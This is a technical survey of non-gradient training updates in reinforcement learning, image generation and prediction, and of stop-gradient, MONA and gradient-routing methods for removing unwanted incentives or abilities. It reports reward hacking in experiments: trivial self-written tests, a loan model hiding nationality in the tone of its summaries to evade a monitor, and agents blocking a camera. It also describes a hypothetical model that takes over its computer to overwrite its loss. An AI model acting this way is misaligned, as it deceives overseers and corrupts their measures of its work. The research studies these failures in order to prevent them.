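Nota and Thomas give another example, in which training approaches the worst possible policy. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing action a₁ over action a₂ in every state. They set γ = 0, so Q includes only the immediate reward. In the first state, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ loses 1. Both actions lead to the second state, where a₂ immediately earns 4 more than a₁, but always choosing a₁ eventually leads to a reward of 100.

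The first state contributes 2 times the derivative of p to the update, and the second contributes −4 times it. The 100 has no effect, because Q excludes later rewards and the update leaves out how actions change the states that follow. The net update is −2 times the derivative of p, so p falls towards zero while θ goes to minus infinity. A policy that always chooses a₂ has a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, and no policy does worse on either measure.

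The harm in this example comes from following the wrong objective rather than from lacking one. The example has one parameter, so its update must have an exact potential, which is −2p. The discounted return is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so ascending this potential means descending the discounted return. With the outer discount in place, the second state's contribution would have been multiplied by γ = 0, and training would have moved towards a₁.

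Setting γ to zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. Sharing a parameter among several states is not unusual either, since any neural network policy does this.

### Separate and shared parameters

In the two-state example, where no potential exists, training does no such harm. The update F is the gradient of the return, σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), with its first component multiplied by γ. The return rises at the rate γ[σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)]² + [σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)]², which is always positive.

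When γ is above zero, rescaling one parameter turns F into an ordinary gradient. If θ₁ = √γ·φ, plain gradient ascent on the return with respect to φ and θ₂ moves θ₁ and θ₂ exactly as F does. For γ = 0.9, the rescaling is about 5%. The corresponding metric is constant, so this is a much more modest change than using the metrics of Shoji and colleagues, which can differ at every parameter setting.

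A tabular policy has separate parameters for each state. The outer discount affects only how much each state counts, so dropping it multiplies each state's part of ∇J_γ by a positive factor, the ratio of expected visits to discounted expected visits. If γ is above zero, the update still has a positive inner product with ∇J_γ, and small steps still increase the discounted return.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch*. They prove that the return converges to the best possible value for two standard kinds of tabular policy. They also show that dropping the outer discount can speed up or slow down the final stage of convergence, depending on how discounting changes the share of time that the best policy spends in each state. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) had already studied updates with arbitrary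 state weights in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, and gave a necessary and sufficient condition on the weights for convergence to the best policy.

When states share parameters, their contributions to a parameter can have opposite signs. Changing how the states are weighted can then reverse the sign of the total, as it does in the worst-policy example. Nota shows that the difference between the update and the gradient of the undiscounted return is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 as the step size shrinks, either the gradient of the undiscounted return goes to zero or the return grows without limit. The return can't grow without limit in a finite task with bounded rewards, so there the gradient goes to zero. The bound is small when γ is close enough to 1, but the constant grows with the number of states and the length of the episode, so at a fixed γ of 0.99 the bound may be too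 loose to be useful for a large task.

In experiments with neural networks, dropping the outer discount sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on three simple tasks and found that, at lower values of γ, the update without the outer discount could learn faster than the corrected one. But on one task, in which an agent must walk past a cliff, the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings. Zhang and colleagues designed tasks in which the reward changes sign partway through the episode, so what the agent learns from late steps is misleading about early ones. Keeping the outer discount worked better on those tasks.

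### A stop-gradient in image generation

Stop-gradients that programmers write on purpose can also remove the potential. Many image generators turn noise into a picture along a path of small steps, each of which requires a run of the network. A flow map is a model that jumps from time t on this path to a later time u in one run. The true map f satisfies

∂ₜf + (∂ₓf)v = 0,

where v is the velocity of the path at point x. The velocity is unknown during training. SGFlow, the method that Goldstein and colleagues published in July 2026, substitutes the model's own estimate of v and puts a stop-gradient on it.

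To prove that this method has no scalar objective in general, they reduce it to one data point with velocity d and two parameters. The parameter θ₁ is the value of ∂ₓf, and θ₂ is the model's estimate of the velocity. The loss is (θ₁d)² − θ₁²(d − θ₂′)², with θ₂ stopped, and differentiating it gives the field

(2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂), 0).

The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is 4θ₁(d − θ₂), and the opposite entry of the matrix is 0. The two entries are equal only if θ₁ is zero or the velocity estimate is already correct.

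In this reduced example θ₂ never moves, so each starting value of θ₂ has its own potential, like the frozen b in the loss ½(a − b′)². But the full method trains the velocity estimate, through a term that amounts to (θ₂ − d)² for a single data point. This term makes the second component of the field 2(θ₂ − d). Because the term depends only on θ₂, the off-diagonal entries don't change, and the field still has no potential.

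SGFlow has the right solutions even though its update has no potential. Goldstein and colleagues prove that its stationary points are exactly those of a loss that uses the true velocity. They also analyse Meanflow, an earlier method, on one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. With stop-gradients, Meanflow's update is not a gradient, and it leads to the correct values. Removing the stop-gradients makes the update the gradient of an ordinary loss, but it then leads to a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 1.

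A theorem about stationary points does not guarantee that training will reach them. In practice, SGFlow had mixed results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With 10 sampling steps it had the best score of the four methods tested, 4.00 on a scale where lower is better, but with a single step it scored 37.29, compared with Meanflow's 8.67.

### Non-gradient updates without a stop-gradient

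Evolution strategies train a network without differentiating it. They add random noise to the weights, score many noisy copies, and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. If the noise is Gaussian and independent for every weight, the expected update is the gradient of a fixed function, the average score of the noisy copies. EGGROLL, a version for large language models, saves memory by building the noise for each weight matrix from much thinner matrices, so the noise matrix often has rank one.

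In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show that this saving can leave the update without a potential, a function whose gradient it follows. They prove that the expected update is a gradient for every objective in a broad class, and for every noise level, only if the noise has the same distribution in all directions. Low-rank noise does not meet this condition. In one of their constructions, setting all weights to zero is a strict local maximum of both the score and its noisy average. Yet the expected update pushes nearby weights away from zero along one direction, so neither can be the function that training improves near that point.

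The construction uses noise that is large compared with the bumps in the objective. On a quadratic objective, the expected update is exactly the gradient at any rank. More generally, the leading error specific to low-rank noise is proportional to the noise variance divided by the rank. EGGROLL has also trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it has been useful even though its update may not be a gradient.

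The updates in the image classifiers of Peng and colleagues, whose code pairs a loss with the wrong derivative, lack a potential for yet another reason. Let v̄ be the average of the correct gradients of the class scores, weighted by the model's probabilities for the classes, and let w̄ be the same average of the gradients the code supplies. The derivative matrix minus its transpose is v̄w̄ᵀ − w̄v̄ᵀ. This is zero only if the two averages are parallel, so an error in the direction of the average gradient breaks the symmetry that a potential requires at that point, but an error in its length does not.

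### Asymmetry and progress

Failing the symmetry test rules out an exact potential, and with it a fixed reward, but a descent function may still exist. The circling field (−b, a) has no descent function, while the inward spiral (−a − b, a − b) has one. Their derivative matrices have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) for the circle, and (−1, −1) and (1, −1) for the spiral. The off-diagonal entries are identical, so both fields fail the test by the same amount. The matrices differ only in their diagonal entries, which the test does not use.

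## The view that a blocked gradient removes an incentive

A developer may want training to ignore part of what a loss measures. For example, a model that forecasts bank failures can lower its error by judging banks better or by publishing forecasts that frighten depositors and cause the failures it predicted. The loss only compares forecasts with outcomes, so it falls either way. On one view, the developer can remove the model's incentive to use the unwanted route by leaving the loss as it is and blocking the gradient through that route, because training then never strengthens whatever in the model makes use of it. This method deliberately makes the update differ from the gradient of the stated objective, whereas in the policy gradient papers the difference was an oversight.

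### Legitimate and illegitimate channels

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) describes a loss that depends on the parameters through two channels. The "legitimate" channel is the one through which the developer wants training to reduce the loss, such as by improving the quality of each prediction. The "illegitimate" channel is another way for the model to affect its own loss, such as changing the data it will later have to predict. In two-slot notation, training differentiates O(θ, θ′) through the legitimate slot θ and ignores the illegitimate slot θ′. Demski calls a system that optimises through only some of its channels a partial agent.

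Suppose a model answers a series of questions and can answer one of them in a way that makes a later one easier, losing a little accuracy now and gaining a lot later. The gradient from the later question strengthens the parts of the network that answered it, not the parts that made it easy. The gradient from the earlier question weakens the parts that gave up accuracy. If the same parts do both, the manipulation can persist for a while. But other parts can learn to answer the later question without contributing to the earlier loss of accuracy, and Demski expects these "parasites" to take over eventually.

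A gradient can be blocked even if no programmer inserts a stop-gradient. Supervised learning treats each question as fixed data, so the gradient leaves out any effect of earlier answers on later questions. Reinforcement learning includes such effects because it credits each action with the rewards that follow.

A learner can do worse by ignoring a channel. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for never swerving does well, because opponents swerve first. A learner that trains on one round at a time takes its opponents' behaviour as given, so its training gives it no incentive to build such a reputation.

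Demski asks why partial agents are so common if full optimisers would score better, and tentatively answers that learning produces partial agents by default. Learning needs repeated trials with feedback, and effects that cross from one trial to the next tend to drop out. A commenter attributed this to assuming that data points are independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that doesn't assume this, has the same property. It weights hypotheses by how well they predict, regardless of which hypothesis produced the answers that influenced the data. A hypothesis that exploits the manipulated data without sacrificing accuracy to manipulate it therefore gains weight until the manipulation stops. The argument is informal, and Demski leaves open whether anyone can make it precise.

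### A predictor that influences what it predicts

The case of a forecaster whose forecasts affect events is simple enough to work out exactly. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such forecasters under proper scoring rules. A scoring rule, such as squared error, is proper if honest reports get the best expected score whenever reports don't influence the outcome.

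Suppose that reporting a probability p for some event makes its actual probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, one of a family of linear cases that Oesterheld and colleagues simulate. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.30 − 0.10p.

The expected error falls as p rises, so full optimisation leads to a report of 1.0. The event then has a probability of 0.8, and the expected error is 0.20. The only accurate report is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected error is 0.24. The false report has a lower expected error because it makes the event more predictable. It reduces the event's variance from 0.24 to 0.16, which outweighs the 0.04 that misreporting by 0.2 adds to the error.

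With a stop-gradient on f(p), the loss becomes O(p, p′) = f(p′)(1 − 2p) + p². Its derivative with respect to the first argument, evaluated at p′ = p, is 2p − 2f(p) = p − 0.6. Training therefore moves the report to 0.6 from either side and stops there, although the full gradient is still −0.10. Moving from a report of 1.0 to 0.6 raises the expected error from 0.20 to 0.24. In the earlier example with ½(a − b)², the update with a stop-gradient always lowered the original loss, but here it can raise it.

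The stopped update still has an exact potential, as does any smooth update with one parameter. Here it is gradient descent on ½(p − 0.6)². If the model reports θ plus a little random noise, rewarding each report p with −½(p − 0.6)² gives the same expected update. This example therefore meets all four senses of rewriting.

To write down that loss or reward, however, the developer must already know that 0.6 is the accurate report, which requires knowing how the world reacts to reports. Training with the stop-gradient requires only the outcomes. If Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the gradient of (Y − p)² with Y held constant is 2(p − Y), which averages 2(p − f(p)). If the world's reaction changed to 0.2 + 0.5p, the accurate report would be 0.4, and training with the same code would lead to it, while minimizing ½(p − 0.6)² would still lead to 0.6.

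With more than one report, the stopped field may have no potential. Suppose a model reports on two events, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.5p₁, so that its first report influences the second event. The stopped field is (2p₁ − 1, 2p₂ − 0.6 − p₁). Its derivative matrix has rows (2, 0) and (−1, 2), which is not symmetric, so the field has no potential. Training still settles at the accurate reports, 0.5 and 0.55. Under full optimisation, the model would report about 0.53 for the first event, slightly misstating it to make the second more predictable. Similarly, the model in Demski's example gives up accuracy on one question to make another easier.

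Earlier work on "performative prediction" names the two kinds of solution. A report is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its own influence on outcomes is counted. It is performatively stable if no other report would score better on the outcomes that the original report brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report scores best, the stable reports are exactly the accurate ones. Optimal reports are almost never accurate if the world's reaction varies at random in a suitably smooth way. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the average distance between the optimal report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

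Repeated retraining also leads to stable reports. If a developer starts with a report of 1.0, then repeatedly observes the outcomes and fits the best report to them, the reports are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6.

But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy gradient on the same score would bring the incentive back. It would favour reports near 1.0, which have the lowest average error. Although the developer measures performance by squared error in both cases, using it as a loss with outcomes as fixed data leads to 0.6, while reversing its sign and using it as a reward leads to 1.0.

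### Which accurate report training selects

There may be several accurate reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability p, the actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate.

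With squared error, the stop-gradient update moves p in the direction of f(p) − p, which is negative between 0.1 and 0.6 and positive between 0.6 and 0.9. A report that starts below 0.6 therefore ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Two copies of the same program could start at 0.59 and 0.61 and lead to run probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and each final report would match the probability it produced. Full optimisation would lead to a report of 1.0 and a run probability of 0.946. The expected error would then be 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9.

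Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, warn that the accurate report a predictor settles on depends on where training starts and on details of the procedure. They still consider a stop-gradient safer than full optimisation. A predictor that maximises its score scores higher with some accurate reports than with others, so it has an incentive, unrelated to honesty, to steer events. With a stop-gradient, no goal guides which accurate report emerges, but nothing favours a good outcome either. The approach is safe if the only accurate report is harmless, or if most accurate reports are. They add that a predictor might influence events while searching for an accurate report, and they think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot affect.

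### Changing the scoring rule instead

A developer may be able to get accurate reports by changing the score, even without knowing exactly how the world reacts to them. Oesterheld and colleagues show this for events with two possible outcomes. If the developer knows an upper limit on how strongly reports influence the event, some scoring rule keeps the optimal report as close to the truth as the developer likes.

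Such rules penalize small errors very unevenly across probabilities. Their construction uses an exponential function, and for a reaction with slope 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, the penalty for a small error is about 360 times as large near a probability of ⅔ as near ½. A model trained on this rule might therefore predict badly near ½. Every proper rule that achieves such accuracy has this problem, and the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the influence's strength.

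*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) changes the score in another way, by making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A decision maker asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. Earlier work had proved that a single predictor's forecasts could not reliably lead to the best action, and the paper shows that several predictors can overcome this limitation.

### Stopping credit at each step

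A model that takes many actions can use early ones to make later rewards easier to earn. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meant to prevent reward hacks that need several steps. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for the reward in its own step. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer rates how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, and this rating is part of the step's reward.

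MONA therefore changes both the reward and the update. In the policy gradient version, the program first splits each recorded episode into single-step episodes, which changes how training assigns credit. It then adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, unless the reward already includes it. Splitting the episodes gives the policy gradient without its outer discount, at γ = 0. Nota and Thomas proved that this update is not always the gradient of a function.

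Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what influences what to show the effect on incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of influence runs from its action through that variable to something it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by setting up a hack that increases reward at a later step.

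The MONA paper compares the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same feedback so that any difference would come from credit assignment. In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their being valid and correct, not on their covering the whole problem. The model was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

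After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

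On another task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The labels in this artificial data matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

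Ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model had learned to describe English applicants, whose correct label was always "reject", more negatively than Welsh ones. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. The model apparently tended not to mention nationality even before training, so the monitor had little effect.

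In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for each of two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data released with the original code. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

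An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tried the hack during training. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always hacked the reward in Camera Dropbox. Training with MONA removed the hack and taught the agent the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch. This is better evidence about incentives than the other comparisons, because the agent was already hacking when MONA training began.

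### Where the incentive can return in MONA

MONA blocks credit for later rewards only if the approval doesn't include them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make a decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval in place of the overseer's judgement. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Credit still didn't pass from one step to the next, but the approval included the later reward.

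At the extreme, the overseer could play out the whole episode and use the final reward as approval, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval is safest when it reflects only what the overseer expects to happen, but this also limits what the model can learn. MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under that policy, but an overseer will not approve a very good move without seeing why it is good. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

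Some hacks also fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA does not protect against this. MONA also does not guarantee that longer hacks will not occur. An early move that helps a later hack may also be rewarded immediately, and training would then reinforce it anyway.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. The best learned version produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little opportunity to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

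An incentive can also exist without having a visible effect. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment where two agents bid in a series of auctions and could both gain by taking turns to win cheaply. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to find this strategy. The agents tried various ways of colluding and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding against each other, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up.

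### Selection outside the gradient

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes several meanings of "having an incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the learner adopts the behaviour. In these terms, a stop-gradient hides an incentive but does not remove it. When the predictor reports 0.6, a report of 1.0 would still have a lower error, and some other part of the training process may respond to that difference.

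Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to look for this. One is a prediction task with two targets that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one target adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on that step, but it makes the other target perfectly predictable on the next step by removing its random variation.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

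| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by ½ and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained the agent with a policy gradient that counts only the immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, the incentive to influence its own future has still affected training.

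Ordinary gradient training almost never revealed the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the step size. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner's gradient still did not account for future performance. With large populations, however, many learners cooperated or made the prediction that lowered their immediate performance. Selection acts on measured performance, which includes the benefits of a learner's own earlier behaviour.

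This is partly because selection covers a longer period than the gradient does, but the effect appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between steps. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is now receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Suppose one of five cooperating agents starts to defect. It earns ½ and selection copies it, but on the next step its earlier defection lowers its reward to −½, and it becomes the agent that selection replaces.

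Two further experiments separated these explanations. In the first, a policy gradient on the total reward over an interval replaced the selection step, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually picks the better one, and showed that the correlation can be enough to produce cooperation without any outer loop. Q-learning also counted only immediate rewards, yet 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so its estimates for the two actions came out nearly equal. It began with one artificial memory of defecting and earning −½, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

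In 2019, a commenter on Demski's post suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce models that sacrifice present performance for future gains, but later withdrew the argument. Demski doubted that the effect would last, because the parameters behind it could mutate away. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that selection can maintain such behaviour, at least in very simple tasks with large populations. A developer who searches over training settings and keeps the runs with the best measured results also selects in this way. Treutlein and Hudson likewise argue that, for predictors, a search for the learning algorithm with the best total score would favour algorithms that exploit their influence on events, even if the inner training uses stop-gradients.

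Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the next learner to arrive benefits from whatever the previous one did there. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping prevented the problem in every run.

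Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. A recommender could therefore improve its predictions by changing its users' tastes or by driving away users who were hard to predict. Both changes happened even with ordinary training. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the environment grew too different for one recommender to suit them all.

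They also explain why a developer might prefer hiding an incentive to penalising the behaviour. A recommender penalised for every change in users' preferences has an incentive to keep those preferences fixed, so it might withhold a good argument that would change users' minds. A recommender that simply has no incentive to change preferences would gain nothing by interfering.

### Goals inside the trained model

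A gradient can only determine which behaviour training reinforces, and a trained model might have goals of its own. Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments under Demski's post. Training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Suppose its goal is a low value in the memory location that stores its loss. During training, the way to achieve this is to give good answers, so the model performs well and there is nothing for the gradient to correct. Once the model understands its situation well enough, it might output text that exploits a bug in the software that reads its answers, then take over the computer and overwrite the stored loss, even though no gradient ever passed through that route.

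The first reply accepted that this was possible but called it very unlikely. It argued that training should favour goals that are simple and easy to define in terms of the model's inputs, whereas a goal about a memory location requires a detailed understanding of the computer. It compared this to evolution, which gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. Wei Dai answered that simple goals would fit the training data less well if the data were varied enough, so with enough training and computing power, training would eventually select a goal defined by the stored loss. Another commenter described how a model might acquire such a goal gradually. The model might start with the goal of giving accurate answers, learn that accurate answers always match a certain value in memory, and then adopt that value as its goal instead.

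Demski agreed that training on one question at a time does not by itself stop a model from interfering with its training labels, but thought it comes close to doing so. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agents as long as "the rules of the game remain intact". Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit for MONA. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides for multi-step hacks, but a model that has learned to favour them in some other way may still pursue them.

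An honest model reports the probability it believes, while an error-minimising model reports whatever will give it the lowest error. On historical data, which no report can change, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Treutlein and Hudson see this as a reason for hope, because a model gains nothing in training by learning to influence events. But a model that already aims for low error loses nothing either, so training on such data does not penalise that aim. Once reports start to affect events, as in the example where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest model reports 0.6 and the error-minimising model reports 1.0. If training then continued on the new outcomes, the stop-gradient update would push the report of 1.0 down towards 0.6, provided the model had not found a way to interfere with the training itself.

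## The view that gradients decide where in a network something is learned

Developers can also change the update to control where in a network training stores a skill. Two networks can behave identically but rely on different parameters, so deleting the same parameters from both can affect them differently. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed masking gradients differently for different data, so that each kind of data trains its own part of the network. The accompanying forum post calls this "qualitatively different" from training that works only through a loss on behaviour.

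The main use of gradient routing is to remove unwanted abilities. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the method, Turner (2024) gives the example of a model that is trained to help with machine learning research but also learns human psychology, which it might use to manipulate the people it works for.

### Expand, route, ablate

The procedure for removing an ability has three steps. First, the developer adds new units with random parameters to some of the network's layers. Next, the developer trains the enlarged network from scratch on all the data. On examples of the unwanted ability, called forget data, the whole network makes the prediction, but in the expanded layers the gradient mainly updates the new units. The original units in those layers learn at a reduced rate, which can be zero or negative. All other examples, called retain data, update the network as usual. Finally, the developer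 deletes the new units and trains the network briefly on retain data to repair the damage caused by the deletion.

The masks are stop-gradients that depend on the data. If a unit outputs x, the program replaces x with m·x + (1 − m)·stop(x), where stop(x) has the same value as x but a derivative of zero. The derivative with respect to x is then m, so setting m to 0 for some examples and 1 for others controls which examples send gradients back through the unit, without changing any prediction in the forward pass.

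### Why a reward cannot choose the location

A reward only scales the direction that the policy gradient computes for a sampled action. If that direction is (3, 4), a reward of 2 gives (6, 8) and a reward of −1 gives (−3, −4). A reward cannot produce (0, 4), because (0, 4) is not a multiple of (3, 4), but multiplying the direction componentwise by the mask (0, 1) can.

This argument covers a single sample, but training averages over many. Suppose there are three equally likely actions, with directions (3, 4), (−3, 0) and (0, −4). Rewarding only the first action and masking the first parameter gives an average update of (0, 4/3). Rewarding the first two actions equally, with no mask, gives the same average, because the 3 and −3 cancel. So at this parameter setting, a different reward can replace the mask.

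No such replacement exists if every sample's direction lies along the same line. Suppose a model's output depends only on R + F, and the developer will keep the parameter R and delete F. Every direction is a multiple of (1, 1), so any reward changes R and F equally. If a skill requires R + F = 2 and both parameters start at 0, training with a reward ends at (1, 1), and deleting F leaves half of the skill. With the mask (0, 1), training ends at (0, 2), and deleting F removes all of it. Both settings earn the same expected reward, so no reward can favour the second.

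A loss on the parameters can favour learning a skill in F, the part of the network that will be deleted, over learning it in R, the part that stays. For example, the loss ½(R + F − 2)² + ½R² has its only minimum at (R, F) = (0, 2), and ordinary gradient descent reaches it without a mask. The second term is half the squared output of the network after F is deleted, so it penalises any skill that would remain. The argument from location therefore rules out rewards on the model's behaviour, but not every loss. It also leaves open whether a routed update is exactly the gradient of some function.

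Cloud and colleagues say that routing shapes a model's internals without modifying the loss. This is true of the masks, but the full methods often change the loss too. In one experiment, they trained a network to encode images of the digits 0–4 in one half of its internal code and 5–9 in the other, which also required a strong penalty on the size of the code. Later methods switch off the designated region for some of the data, which changes the loss on that data.

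### Data without labels

A developer who can label hazardous data could leave it out of training, which is called data filtering. But labels for large datasets are never complete, so a filtered model still learns from the hazardous examples they miss. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing handles missed examples better because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the designated region. The region also contributes to predictions on unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

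Suppose that in the R + F example, half of the training examples of the skill are labelled and update only F, while the rest update both parameters. F then grows twice as fast as R, and training ends at R = ⅔ and F = 4/3, so deleting F leaves a third of the skill. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half, a network without F could have learned the whole skill from the remaining examples, given enough training. If all the labelled examples had come first, F would have reached 2 and R would have stayed at 0.

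Nardo (2025) similarly argues in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a model does not need to store knowledge a second time if it can use the designated region, and a commenter identified this as the main point the argument depends on. In the R + F example, the claim is only partly true unless the labelled data come first. The claim also requires the region to be active on unlabelled data. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each kind of data its own module and runs only one module per layer at a time. When Cloud and colleagues tested it with incomplete labels, the main module learned the unwanted material from the unlabelled examples.

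The 2024 experiments were small. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, routing removed the ability to predict stories about forests and trees better than filtering did when labels were missing, but it also made the model worse at other stories. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and deletion still harmed predictions of other words in virology texts. After some retraining, the loss on virology was 0.18 higher than before deletion, and the loss on ordinary web text was 0.03 higher. A reader in the forum discussion of *Gradient Routing* objected that the virology retraining used only two examples. With the same retraining data for both, the virology gap fell to about 0.1.

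Another experiment trained an agent to reach one kind of square on a small grid and avoid another, but only in some episodes could the reward depend on the kind of square. Routing with labels for 5% of the squares did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model.

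### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, redesigned the method and tested it more thoroughly. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, works on transformers, the usual architecture for language models. It reserves a few units and attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words, in every layer. Training treats three groups of data differently:

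| Data | Prediction uses | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Reserved parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All parameters |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Network without the reserved parameters | Remaining parameters only |

The step in the third row prepares the network for the deletion that follows training. The mask in the first row also differs from the 2024 version, which blocked gradients at the outputs of units. That also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and forget data still updates some later parameters. Selective Gradient Masking computes the ordinary gradient for every parameter and then sets the unwanted entries to zero.

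The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, and the goal was to remove the model's Spanish. The model had 64 million parameters, and Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 units in each layer for Spanish. They hid the labels of a varying share of the Spanish stories. Whenever labels were missing, the new method removed more Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version. Its model predicted English slightly worse than the filtered model did. With 1% of the Spanish labels missing, its final English loss matched the loss the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

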